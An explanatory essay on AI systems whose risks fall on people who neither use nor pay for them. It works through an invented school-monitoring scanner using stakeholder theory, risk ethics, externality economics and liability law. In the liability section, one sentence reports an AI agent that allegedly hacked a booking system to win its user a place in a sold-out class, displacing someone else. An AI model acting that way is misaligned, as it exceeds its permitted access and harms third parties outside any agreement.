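# When the people who bear an AI system's risks neither use it nor pay for it

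## Who pays for an AI system, who uses it and who bears its risks

The risks of an AI system often fall on people other than its buyer. If a hospital buys software that drafts doctors' notes, a wrong note can harm a patient. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, an applicant who drops off the list may never learn that the software exists. *Stakeholder asymmetry* is a term for situations in which some people have the benefit and control while others bear the risk. It also occurs outside AI, and people who live under an airline's flight path are in much the same position.

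### An invented school district

In this invented example, a school district with 20,000 students buys software that scans their school accounts for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide or of bringing a gun to school. The software costs $120,000 a year and saves administrators $300,000 in staff time on monitoring they used to do by hand.

Each year 20 of the students are in real danger. The software finds 18 of them (90%) and misses two. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 19,980, which produces about 200 *false alarms* a year. One of these students might have written a grim short story for English class. A wrongly flagged student may spend an hour in the counsellor's office or have police come to the door, and a teacher may spend an afternoon explaining the assignment.

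Suppose that all these errors, including the missed students, cost students and teachers an estimated $400,000 a year. The district bears $40,000 of that, say in compensation and legal fees, and students and teachers bear the other $360,000. The $400,000 is the least certain number in the example. The software's price is on an invoice, but someone has to estimate the harm to a fifteen-year-old whose school treated them as a suspect for a week.

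| Role | Who it is in the district | What they can do if the software works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Payer: buys the system and can cancel the contract | The school district | Cancel |
| Vendor: builds and sells the system | The software company | Fix it, or risk losing the customer |
| Deployer: puts the system to work | The school district again | Change the settings, or who reads the alerts |
| End user: operates the system or acts on its output | Administrators who read alerts | Double-check an alert, complain to the district |
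| Captive user: must use a system that someone else chose | Students, who need the accounts for schoolwork | Write less in the account |
| Risk-bearer: would suffer if the system failed, or worked as intended against them | Students and teachers, and some parents | Complain afterwards |

The payer and the deployer are the same body in this example, but a state agency could pay for software that the district then runs. The end of the last definition matters because a scan that works as designed can still send the principal something that a student wrote to a friend and has every right to keep private. Real districts have bought monitoring software, weapon detectors and programs that score teachers, but none had figures as simple as these.

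### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Long before language models, designers had terms for part of this distinction. The terms come from value sensitive design, a method for building values such as privacy and fairness into technology from the start. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) traces the method's development since the mid-1990s. An earlier overview by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, defines direct stakeholders as the people and organisations that interact with a computer system or its output, and indirect stakeholders as everyone else affected by the system's use. It gives the example of computerised medical records, whose designers often considered direct stakeholders such as insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little thought to the privacy of patients, who are indirect stakeholders.

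The same overview describes a study that shows why it can matter to ask both groups. Peter Kahn and colleagues covered an office window with a large screen showing the same view live, to find out whether it could give office workers some of the benefits of a real view. The people in the office were direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza outside, who didn't know they were on the screen, were indirect stakeholders. The researchers surveyed 750 passers-by, interviewed 30 in depth, and asked the people in the office some of the same questions. Men in the plaza were more likely than men in the office to worry about the display of people's images, while women's concern did not differ between the two groups. A team that consulted only the people in the office would therefore have underestimated concern among the men outside, but not among the women.

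Ordinary user-centred design would have considered only the people using the system in the office. Its aim, according to *Methods*, a teaching text from the University of Washington, is largely to improve the interaction between user and system, and its usual measure is usability. The international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO, 2019) defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction.

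In the invented district, the specified users are administrators, so false alarms lower the software's usability only by wasting administrators' time, maybe ten minutes to read an alert and close it. The measurement leaves out the student's bad week. If the vendor adds a button that forwards any alert to the parents with one click, administrators get through their alerts faster and usability goes up, but a wrongly flagged student is worse off than before. Friedman and colleagues borrow a similar case from the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, in which a program looks for benefit fraud by asking applicants for unemployment benefits many personal questions and comparing the answers. The program could score very well on usability and still be an intrusion that people would not accept.

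ISO chose the term "human-centred" over "user-centred" to signal that the standard also addresses effects on people who are not typically considered users, but acknowledged in the same note that people often treat the terms as synonyms. The standard's own principles probably add to the confusion by calling for the involvement of users throughout and for "user-centred evaluation". ISO reviewed and confirmed the text in 2025. Practice may be narrower than the standard. In slides for a 2025 design course at MIT, Satyanarayan says designers often think about how the person who purchases a product will use it. In the district, no one person does both, because the district buys the software and its administrators read the alerts.

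### Where the distinction runs out

"Everyone else whom the system affects" is a very large group. Friedman and colleagues admit that for some designs it could probably include every human being, and *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) raises the same worry about AI systems that are open to the public. As a rule of thumb, Friedman and colleagues suggest starting with indirect stakeholders who are strongly affected, or with large groups that are mildly affected. In the district, that would mean either the roughly 200 students with false alarms and the two whom the software missed, or all 20,000 whose messages it scans, and the rule doesn't determine which group comes first.

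A sharper objection is that the definition picks out the wrong people. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) imagine software that predicts for a judge whether a defendant will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison gains if the software overestimates that risk, because more people go to prison. Because the software affects the owner, the definition counts the owner as a stakeholder whose perspective should be valued. It does not count a legislator who makes the rules for such software but is unaffected by it. To ensure that the legislator is unaffected, the paper uses the example of an alien, elected by the people of Earth, who lives light-years away and has nothing to gain or lose.

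Ajmani and colleagues propose fixing the definition by adding a test of legitimacy, which is whether there is a moral or contractual obligation to the person. This deals with the prison owner but helps less in the school district. The payer passes the test because it has a contract, but it was never at risk of being forgotten. A student has no contract with the vendor, so her claim depends entirely on a moral obligation, and a definition cannot establish that anyone owes her one. Ajmani and colleagues also draw on a scheme from management research that considers power and urgency as well as legitimacy. Under that scheme, a wrongly flagged student has an urgent and arguably legitimate claim but almost no power.

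The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders also leaves out power. Northeastern University's *Challenges*, a guide to the method, lists a project's sponsor as a direct stakeholder, alongside the users. A school district that signs the contract for a classroom app and a student who is required to use it are therefore both direct stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that power in an organisation often cuts across their distinction. Their example is assembly-line workers, who may be direct or indirect stakeholders and have no control in either case. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes control into account by distinguishing three roles: people exposed to a risk, people who benefit from it and people who decide about it.

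### Three patterns

Once use, benefit and choice are separate questions, three patterns come apart. They call for different remedies.

**Some people bear an AI system's risks without ever using it.** In the district, they include the parent whom the police wake at midnight and a friend at another school whose messages are in a scanned account. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of patients whose doctors use a language model to take clinical notes. *Methods* distinguishes bystanders, who encounter a technology by accident, from data subjects, such as drivers whose licence plates a police camera records. Many of these people don't know the system exists, so they can't object to it. A better interface or an opt-out button doesn't help them because they never see the screen.

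**The risk-bearer has to use the system.** A student in the district types into the scanned account all day because she has to submit her homework there. It is debatable whether this makes her a direct stakeholder, since she uses the account but the scanner is used on her. It matters more that she cannot leave. Ziems and colleagues observe that most end users of language models have little influence over their design, but someone who chose a chatbot can at least stop using it. Because the student's account is compulsory, her daily logins are not evidence that she approves of the system, and neither are the high usage figures a vendor might report to the district.

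The OECD (2022), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a framework for classifying AI systems that covers who uses a system and whom it affects. It also has an entry for "optionality", which covers whether users can opt out and whether they can challenge or correct the output. In one worked example, the user is a bank employee and the optionality entry reads "Cannot opt out". The weakness of this entry is that it is about users, when other people also need a way to correct errors, such as a parent with a false report in a child's file.

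**The people who bear the risk also benefit, but had no say.** The software finds 18 students in real danger, and some of them may be alive because of it. Nobody knows in September which 20 students will be in danger, so every student gets a little protection. Northeastern University asks that people who carry the burdens of a technology also have access to its benefits, and the district can say with some justification that its students do. If all students are treated alike, each has about a 1 in 1,100 chance per year of being in danger and found, and a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm. One sensible student might accept those odds because the danger is much more serious than a false alarm, while another might refuse them. Even if the odds are worth accepting, students can still object that the district never asked them.

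A student can fit the last two patterns at once, and none of the three proves a conflict of interest. Nakao and Yokota (2023), in *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions*, compare the experts who work with decision software and the people who receive the decisions. A patient and a doctor both want an accurate diagnosis, so the patient loses little by leaving the software to the doctor. With software that predicts reoffending, the judge wants the most accurate predictions overall, while a defendant cares above all about not being wrongly labelled dangerous. The invented district seems closer to the second case, because an administrator worries about missing a student the software should have flagged, while a student who is fine worries about being flagged by mistake. In most software of this kind, a more sensitive setting misses fewer students but raises more false alarms, and only the administrator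 takes part when the district picks the setting.

### One person in several roles

One person can hold several of the roles in the table above. A teacher in the district who receives the alerts about her own class is an end user. If the district also buys software that scores teachers on their students' test results, she is a risk-bearer of that system, and if she has to enter her own class data into it, she is a captive user as well. Friedman and colleagues give a milder example from a project that simulates the growth of cities. An urban planner who uses the simulation at work is a direct stakeholder, and she is also an indirect stakeholder because she lives in the area whose roads it helps to plan.

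Changing a system's design can also change people's roles. In the medical example in *Methods*, patients without access to their records are indirect stakeholders. They become direct stakeholders when the hospital gives them a login, while their families stay indirect. The district could likewise make students direct stakeholders by letting them see their own flags. That would be useful because a student could then point out that a flagged "threat" was a line from *Macbeth*, though she still could not cancel the contract.

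This makes it harder to find out what people think. Design teams often work with personas, invented typical people who each stand for one group of users. Friedman and colleagues instead let one persona belong to several groups. The teacher's case shows why. If the district asks her only whether the alerts she reads are clear, she may well say yes, and the district will record her as satisfied. Someone also has to ask her what she thinks of the software that scores her.

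## Moral arguments about imposing risk on people who do not gain from it

If the district does ask its teachers and students what they think, it will learn who objects. Whether an objection should stop the purchase is a moral question, and philosophers who write about risk disagree on it. Some add up everyone's gains and losses, while others ask what rights each person at risk has or what she could reasonably refuse.

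### Who decides, who benefits and who pays

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff sorts risky situations by who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk. One party can hold all three roles, or two or three parties can divide them, which gives five possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example in the invented district |
|---|---|
| One party decides, benefits and pays | An administrator has the software scan her own account |
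| One party decides and benefits, another pays | The district buys the software only to save staff time, and students live with the false alarms |
| One party decides, another benefits and pays | The district buys the software to protect students, who also live with the false alarms |
| One party decides and pays, another benefits | A teacher gives up her evenings to double-check alerts for her students |
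| Three different parties | A state agency orders the scanning, students are safer, and teachers lose afternoons explaining assignments |

The second arrangement, which economists call an externality, is the hardest to defend. The district's software fits partly into this arrangement and partly into the third. Students bear the risk throughout, but the district gains when the software saves $300,000 of staff time, and students gain when it finds 18 of them in danger. Finding those 18 doesn't justify every false alarm, because some may happen only to save staff time. For example, a person with ten more minutes might have recognised that the short story was fiction.

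### Adding up gains and losses

The expected utility of a choice is the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes, *p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …*, where *u* is an outcome's value and *p* is its probability. When a choice affects several people, the usual method is to add up their expected utilities and pick the choice with the highest total. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes this as the dominant approach in risk analysis. On this approach, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total expected harm, regardless of who gets the benefits and who suffers the harm.

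Suppose the software adds no protection because it finds only students whom staff would have found by hand, and its errors cost students and teachers $100,000 a year instead of $400,000. If the staff savings and the software's price stay the same, the sum is $300,000 − $120,000 − $100,000 = $80,000. By that sum, the district should buy the software, even though no student or teacher gains anything.

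Hansson describes a polluting factory in Sweden. Its economic benefits to the whole country exceed the health risks, but the neighbours bear all of the risk and receive little of the money. He also imagines a gas leak at a chemical plant. Only one repairman is competent to fix it, and he would have a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 compared with 10 for releasing the gas. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

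Adding up expected harms still has a good deal in its favor. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, the belts will save about 100 people a year, because chance evens out over many accidents. Similarly, the district can forecast 200 false alarms a year fairly safely across 20,000 accounts, so it can reduce actual harm by choosing whichever of two scanners is expected to do less harm. Refusing to add up harms can also hurt people. In the district, it could mean that nobody finds some students who are in danger.

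Bovens uses British figures in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others* to describe a comparable choice that doctors face with cancer screening. Screening lowers the share of women aged 50 to 70 who die of breast cancer from 2% to 1.5%, but it also leads to treatment for another 1.5% whose disease would never have troubled them. It saves about 1,300 lives a year, with three needless treatments for every death prevented. Many women decline screening once they hear these figures. The district's software raises about 11 false alarms for every student it correctly identifies. A false alarm is usually much milder than cancer treatment, but students can't decline the scan.

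Someone who likes the method but dislikes the Swedish factory can adjust the sum with a formula from Bovens that marks down unequal prospects. Suppose one person can expect 16 units of well-being and another 4. The plain average is 10. A decision-maker with a moderate dislike of inequality averages the square roots and squares the result: ((4 + 2)/2)² = 9. An arrangement that gave both people 9.5 would then be better, although its plain average is lower. The adjustment makes it harder to justify burdening students for administrators' sake, but doesn't rule it out. If the better-off person's prospect rises from 16 to 25 while the other's falls from 4 to 3, the adjusted value rises from 9 to about 11.3.

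Two risks with the same average loss can also differ in how bad their worst outcome is. Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, imagines someone who can save a choking neighbour only by breaking down a third person's door. The rescuer can kick it in, or use explosives that have a small chance of burning down the house. Even if the expected loss is equal, the owner may reasonably care much more about losing the house than about losing the door. A student might likewise prefer ten dull conversations with a counsellor to one visit from armed police, whatever the average harm of each.

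### A right against exposure

Hansson proposes that each person has a presumptive right, one that holds unless something overrides it, not to have others expose her to risks to, say, her health or property. The remaining task is to specify when the right may be overridden. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues for two principles. People have a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason, and they also have a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. The first principle ranks higher because the person acting can choose whether to act, while the person at risk cannot. For the district, this means that administrators have to justify the software before students have to prove any harm.

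About 19,780 students a year are neither in danger nor wrongly flagged, which raises the question of whether the district has wronged them too. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry, whom Steigleder discusses, argued that a risk is not itself a harm. If a toxin makes a quarter of exposed workers ill, perhaps only that quarter have a trait that allows the toxin to work, and the others were never going to fall ill. Perry still thinks that exposing people to risk can violate their rights, and Steigleder gives an example to explain why. Smith finds a pistol on a table, aims it at Jones without checking whether it is loaded, and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, but Smith still acted wrongly because he had to assume beforehand that it might be loaded. On this view, the district owes a justification to all its students, including those whom the software never misreads.

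A strict right against having risk imposed on you would forbid almost everything. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the risk that a resident will die. Robert Nozick asked how improbable a rights-violating harm must be before risking it no longer violates anyone's rights. He pointed out that a tradition in which stealing a pin violates someone's rights has no natural place to set a threshold. A limit of 1 in 50 a year would permit the district's false alarms and a limit of 1 in 1,000 would forbid them, and the idea of a right gives no reason to choose either number. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers thresholds and also the proposal that people may infringe rights if they then compensate those affected. Holm argues that both have serious practical problems. The objection seems to defeat the right unless someone can say where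 the threshold lies.

Steigleder tries to avoid the problem by also considering how serious the harm is and how well the person acting can control the risk. Some risks are generally permissible because banning them would restrict people too much. These include risks that normally cause no harm if people take care, and whose harm would be moderate and temporary. Someone with a bad cold, for example, doesn't have to isolate herself, although she may infect others. They also include grave risks that the person acting can control, among which Steigleder counts attentive driving. All other risks are impermissible without a sufficient reason.

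An hour in the counsellor's office is a moderate and temporary harm, so this part of the software's risk might be permissible. A police visit at midnight is harder to describe that way. The district also doesn't control the error well, since it can expect about 200 false alarms a year. Steigleder's general permission covers only actions whose main moral problem is the risk. The software is certain to read all 20,000 students' accounts, so if reading private messages wrongs students, the low rate of false alarms is no defence. The permission is also based on people's freedom to act, and a public body's freedom to buy software seems a weaker claim than a sick person's freedom to leave the house.

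The district would therefore need one of Steigleder's sufficient reasons. One is consent, and another is that a more basic right can take priority, as when someone damages property to save a life. But he limits this second reason to emergencies and excludes practices that permanently impose serious risk on some people to help others. A scanner that runs all year is such a practice unless it helps the same people it scans.

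His remaining reason fits the district better. A standing practice can be justified if it prevents greater risks that people could not otherwise prevent, and if it leaves everyone affected better protected. Criminal courts will sometimes convict innocent people, but if people's rights require courts, the courts may impose this risk provided they take precautions against error. The district could make the same argument about false alarms, but it would have to show that students are safer overall with the software than with either the staff who used to do the monitoring or a less sensitive setting. It would also have to help the students whom the software flags by mistake, because Steigleder requires the community to act as an insurer for the unlucky. Flagged students can currently only complain afterwards, without the lawyer and appeal that a defendant has.

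### Fair exchanges of risk

Hansson reaches his own answer by testing a series of rules. Under the first, a risk is justified if it brings a greater benefit to anyone, as in the Swedish factory example. The second requires a greater benefit to the person exposed to the risk, which would stop nearly all traffic because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* calls these the collectivist and individualist principles, and describes finding a principled compromise between them as a major challenge for the field.

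Hansson's compromise is to let people exchange risks. If everyone may drive, you and I put each other at risk, but we may both be better off. He extends this to exchanges of different risks across a whole society. For example, you might live near a factory that makes something you never use, while someone else lives near the factory that makes what you do use. But a society could still give its dangerous work to a lower class that is only slightly better off than it would be outside society altogether. Hansson therefore concludes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

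In the simplest sense, students are not in such an exchange with administrators. If they were, the software would scan administrators' accounts at the same sensitivity, and the police would sometimes wake an administrator because it had flagged a joke. Students do have something like an exchange with one another, in which each accepts a chance of a false alarm in return for some protection, including from a classmate who threatens to bring a gun.

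The test should compare this school with the software to the same school without it. The district might instead treat school as a whole as the exchange, in which students accept some monitoring and receive an education. That would make the test too easy to pass, because almost any student is better off in a school with an unpleasant scanner than with no school, just as Hansson's lower class is slightly better off inside society. After paying for the software, the district has $180,000 left from the staff time it saves, and if it spends this on counsellors, students get a share of the gain. If the software flags the same students year after year, the arrangement may be unfair to those students even if it benefits students on average.

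Steigleder doubts that reciprocity is enough to justify imposing such risks. Pedestrians and cyclists who never drive gain nothing from permission to drive, and when people exchange different risks through long chains, it is hard to tell whether the exchange is equal. A school district would face the same difficulty if it tried to weigh, for each student, a false alarm against a rescue and a share of the budget. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and says it needs further specification.

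### What each student could reasonably reject

Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Contractualists compare objections one person at a time, so small gains to many people don't outweigh one person's serious loss. When an action imposes risk, the verdict can depend on whether they compare objections before anyone knows who will be harmed (*ex ante*) or after (*ex post*).

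Before the school year, each student in the district faces about a 1% chance of a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm lowers a student's well-being by 100 points. Each student's complaint at that point is 1% of 100, or 1 point. By the end of the year, about 200 students have had a false alarm, and each has a complaint of 100 points. A student may not be satisfied to hear that her chance was only 1% when police have come into her home.

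Both versions can permit the software once we count the complaints that students would have against a ban. Suppose that being found is worth 10,000 points to a student in danger, and that nobody would have found the 18 otherwise. Before the fact, each student has an 18 in 20,000 chance of gaining those points, which is worth 9 points and exceeds her complaint of 1 against the software. After the fact, each of the 18 would have a complaint of 10,000 points against a ban, far more than any flagged student's complaint against the software.

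The versions give different results for software that only saves work. Suppose it finds nobody new but spares each administrator drudgery worth 20 points. Before the fact, a student stands to lose 1 point and an administrator to gain 20, so the student's objection is weaker. After the fact, a flagged student has lost 100 points, more than the 20 any administrator gains, so the student can reasonably reject the purchase. The after-the-fact version therefore protects students more when they gain nothing. It can also require changes to software that saves lives. If an extra ten-minute check would prevent a police visit, a flagged student can object to a rule that lets administrators skip it. Checking all 218 or so alerts would take about 36 hours a year.

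This version seems to forbid much that people value, such as building work and road deliveries, because these eventually kill someone and each customer gains only a little from them. Holm (2018), in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, concedes that it appears to prohibit many intuitively permissible activities, but argues that it remains a live option despite recent criticism.

The before-the-fact version depends heavily on the 1% figure. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, describe the "reference class problem": a person's probability changes with the group one counts her in. Suppose 1,000 of the students are still learning English and account for 100 of the 200 false alarms. Their risk is 10% a year, while everyone else's is about 0.5%. A district that quotes 1% to all of them understates the complaint of a student learning English by a factor of ten. The probability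 also depends on the period. Even if every student's risk is 1% a year, each has about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm over twelve years of school, assuming one year's result doesn't affect the next.

### Consent, real and imagined

If a student agrees to the software, much of the problem seems to disappear. Hansson objects that requiring actual consent gives everyone a veto. Any resident could stop her neighbours from driving or burning coal, creating a "society of stalemates". The objection is weaker for software than for coal smoke, because a district can exclude one student's account and scan the others. It partly applies, though, because a student who means to hurt classmates is unlikely to agree to a scan, and her refusal leaves them less safe. A student who opts out also remains partly exposed, because the software still reads what she writes to friends who have not opted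 out.

Imagined consent avoids the veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares two versions, in which people choose the rules of their future society without knowing what position they will have in it. John Harsanyi supposed that they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest expected utility. With the point values above, the software gives students an average gain of 8 points, so they would accept it. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. In the district, the worst position is that of a student in danger whom nobody finds. Two students are in that position with the software and 20 without it, but Rawls's rule depends only on how bad the position is, not on how many people are in it, so it does not favor either option. Rawls was concerned with the order of a whole society, and a scanner may be too small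 a subject for his rule. Still, the two results illustrate Hansson's complaint that people who imagine the same choice may apply different rules to it, in which case imagined consent does not settle whether the risk is acceptable.

Real consent is even weaker when the people at risk are children. Steigleder requires consent to be informed and voluntary. A seven-year-old cannot weigh a false alarm against a small chance of rescue, while a sixteen-year-old probably can, so it would be odd to count their refusals equally. Parents usually consent for their children, but a parent who is terrified of school shootings may accept more false alarms than the child who has to sit through them. If a child cannot get a school account without a parent's signature, the signature mostly shows that the family wants her to be able to do her homework. Imagined consent is more useful here because an adult can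 at least ask what the student would accept if she were older and knew the figures, though the adult may answer with her own preferences instead of the student's.

Employees can understand the terms of a job and still have little choice about accepting them. Steigleder describes a worker who takes a job with dangerous chemicals because the alternative is unemployment. This may be rational, just as it may be rational to accept a risky operation when the alternative is death. But the surgeon did not cause the illness, while the employer could make the workplace safer. The worker's agreement therefore doesn't entitle the employer to expose him to the chemicals, especially if precautions are fairly easy. A teacher who stays in a district after it starts scoring her with software is in a similar position. Her staying is poor evidence that she accepts the scores, and it doesn't justify the district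 in refusing to let her check the data behind them.

Asking the people who bear a risk how much of it they would accept may not help much. Jonker, who writes about dams and factories in developing countries, uses the term "choice displacement" for decisions that are no longer made by the people they matter to most. A worker who needs the job has a reason to seem less worried about risk than she is, because the company can go elsewhere. A teacher without a permanent contract could have the same reason.

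Jonker draws two principles from this. The Participation Principle holds that people have reason to take part in decisions that put them at risk, to the extent that taking part is feasible and makes the decision respond to their own attitude to risk. Jonker leaves open what counts as adequate participation. The Vulnerability Veto applies when participation is infeasible or unreliable. Other things being equal, the decision-maker should then choose the option that puts less risk on the most vulnerable, meaning the one with the better worst case. If two ways of handling alerts do equally well on average, but one sends police first and the other sends a counsellor first, sending the counsellor first looks better. A larger expected benefit can still outweigh the Veto.

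Jonker ties vulnerability to poverty, so applying the Veto to a school stretches it. The Veto also can't settle how sensitive a system that flags students should be, because it offers no way to rank students who are wrongly flagged against those who are missed. Both are vulnerable, and changing the sensitivity to protect one group exposes the other.

Administrators' greater worry about missed students has a parallel in medicine. Bovens discusses a study in which doctors performed more unscheduled caesareans on women who were not doctors than on women who were. His charitable explanation is that a decent person is less willing to risk other people's welfare than her own, and doesn't want to be responsible for a death. He also mentions fees and fear of lawsuits, and notes that the difference vanished in hospitals that paid doctors a fixed salary, which favours fees as the explanation. School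 administrators may have mixed motives too, since a sensitive setting protects students in danger but also spares administrators from having to explain why nobody noticed.

### Paying for the harm

Compensation might justify imposing a risk when consent cannot. Endörfer, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues from within contractualism that banning highly beneficial activities would often be implausible, and that a duty to compensate the people they harm is likely to be an important part of any compromise. The district covers only $40,000 of the estimated $400,000. To pay the other $360,000, it would need twice the $180,000 it has left from saved staff time after buying the software.

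Money also makes up for some losses better than others. Steigleder allows a person to drink coffee over a borrowed book if she can buy a new copy, but not if it is a signed first edition, and he thinks nearly full compensation is realistic only for property. He adds that the person who took the risk must be the one who pays. The district can pay a teacher for a lost afternoon, but it cannot undo a student's week under suspicion, and a payment for a child would normally go to her parents. For employees, extra pay can justify some danger if the employer has already taken all possible precautions and the worker agrees freely with full information. The employer must also ensure that the worker and his family have support if the harm occurs. On that reasoning, a bonus for teachers would not make up for a scoring error that the district could have fixed.

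Some harms that money cannot compensate for can still be repaired. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of such harm beyond what someone could realistically repair. After a false alarm, repair might mean deleting the record, correcting what teachers have heard and apologising to the student. The district's 200 false alarms in a 180-day school year come to slightly more than one a day, so it would have to spend some of the staff time it saves on these repairs.

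## Why a buyer and a vendor can leave other people's losses out of the sum

If the district had to pay for every correction and apology, it would have a good reason to want fewer false alarms. In the invented example, it pays for only a tenth of the harm. The rest is an *externality*, a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. The district and the vendor can agree on a price of $120,000 without either knowing that students and teachers will lose $360,000.

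### The district's sum

Let *B* be the payer's yearly benefit from the software, *P* the price, *H* the harm to other people, and *s* the share of that harm that the payer bears through lawsuits, complaints or lost votes. A payer that considers only its own interests buys when *B − P > sH*. In the district, *s* is 40/400, or 0.1.

| Thousands of dollars a year | District alone | Everyone together |
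|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | +300 | +300 |
| Price | −120 | −120 |
| Harm from errors | −40 | −400 |
| Total | +140 | −220 |

The district therefore buys the software even though total losses exceed total gains. It would stop only if *s*, its share of the harm, rose above (300 − 120)/400 = 0.45, or $180,000.

The right-hand column rests on two assumptions. The first is that the price is a real cost. An extra copy of a program may cost a vendor almost nothing to supply, in which case most of the $120,000 just moves from the district to the vendor, and the overall loss is nearer $100,000. The second is that staff would have found the same 18 students by hand. If nobody would have found them, the benefit of their rescue belongs in the sum and could easily outweigh the loss. A district that considers only its own budget can leave out that benefit too, and so reject software it should buy.

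Payers also decide how much to use a system, such as how many accounts to scan. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI when a security breach would also hurt outsiders. If outsiders lose *e* dollars for every dollar the firm loses, the firm bears 1/(1 + *e*) of the damage, and it never deploys less than would be best for everyone. With Choi's illustrative figures for healthcare, the firm chooses a deployment level of 1.00, while a firm facing no risk would choose 4. Setting *e* to 0.5 in the formula puts the best level for everyone at about 0.10. The gap is smaller for retail, where breaches cost less. There the firm chooses 2.62, and the best level for everyone is 2.08.

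### Buying on other people's behalf

Economists speak of split incentives when one party pays for a system and another lives with the result. Schneier (2005), in *Economics of Information Security*, gives the example of hospital record systems, which had comprehensive billing features for the administrators who specified them but were worse at protecting patients' privacy. The administrators need not have been callous, since people tend to ask for features they will use themselves.

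A principal-agent problem arises when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ from her own. Kolt (2026), who applies the idea to AI agents, names unequal information, discretion and loyalty as sources of trouble. All three are present when a school administrator buys software on behalf of families. She has seen a vendor demonstration that the families haven't, she can choose the sensitivity setting, and she may worry more about being blamed for a student the software misses than about a false alarm. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but parents can't set the administrator's pay and rarely see the alerts.

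This problem would remain even if the district bore the full $400,000, because the administrator doesn't pay it herself. But if an administrator hears about a student's bad week and minds it as if it were her own loss, *s* rises without a lawsuit.

### Could students pay the district to stop?

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that harm of this kind is reciprocal, because protecting one side imposes a loss on the other. In one of his cases, a London confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor who had built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen, and the doctor won in court. Coase pointed out that if bargaining cost nothing, the ruling would not determine whether the machinery ran. If running the machinery was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, the confectioner could pay the doctor to put up with the noise. If it was worth less, the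 doctor could have paid the confectioner to stop, even if he had lost the case.

The same bargain is possible in theory in the district, where the software is worth $140,000 to the payer and costs students and teachers $360,000. Students and teachers could offer the district $250,000 a year to cancel, which would leave both sides $110,000 better off. If students instead had a right to refuse the scan, buying their agreement would cost the district more than the software is worth to it. The district would drop the software in both cases, but students and teachers would pay for that only in the first, and it would be strange to charge children for not being wrongly suspected.

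Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. Split among 20,000 students, the $250,000 comes to $12.50 each to avoid an average loss of $18, but one evening meeting would take time worth more than that to a family. A family can also keep its $12.50 and hope the others pay. Coase concluded that when bargaining is this expensive, the initial legal rights affect how much value people end up with. Teachers with a union are better placed than students because the union can negotiate for all of them at once.

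### Lawsuits

Liability has worked well in some settings. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson compares banks in different countries. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

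A bank customer can see on a statement exactly how much money is missing, but a student may never learn that software prompted the counsellor's questions, and she would probably have to prove both the error and the damage. Even if all $400,000 of harm came from the 200 false alarms, the average would be $2,000, which is less than many lawsuits cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that harm from general-purpose AI can be hard to trace to a design choice, and that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers and users. In the US, immunity rules can also protect public bodies from some claims. Lawsuits have a better chance when one person's loss is large and provable, such as when a teacher loses a job or someone is injured during a police visit.

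The contract between the district and the vendor is little help to the student. It can settle which of them pays if she sues, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it does not shift the loss to or from the person harmed. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports a small example from Australia, where an AI agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a sold-out fitness class and bumped someone else. The person who lost the place was not a party to any agreement between the user and the agent's maker.

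Suppose the law made the vendor pay the $360,000. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes a case in which making an AI provider liable leads it to charge more but leaves everyone's safety investment and profits unchanged. Even without more safety investment, the higher price would be enough to stop the district's purchase. The price would rise to $480,000, and the district's sum, in thousands of dollars, would become 300 − 480 − 40 = −220, the same as the sum for everyone.

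Who pays for the harm matters more for how carefully each party works. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who can follow an AI recommendation or first pay to check it. A mistake harms a third party. If the expert is liable, she checks exactly as much as is best for society, but the developer spends nothing on improving accuracy, because she can't observe that spending and won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but less than is best for society, and the expert may check too little or sometimes too much.

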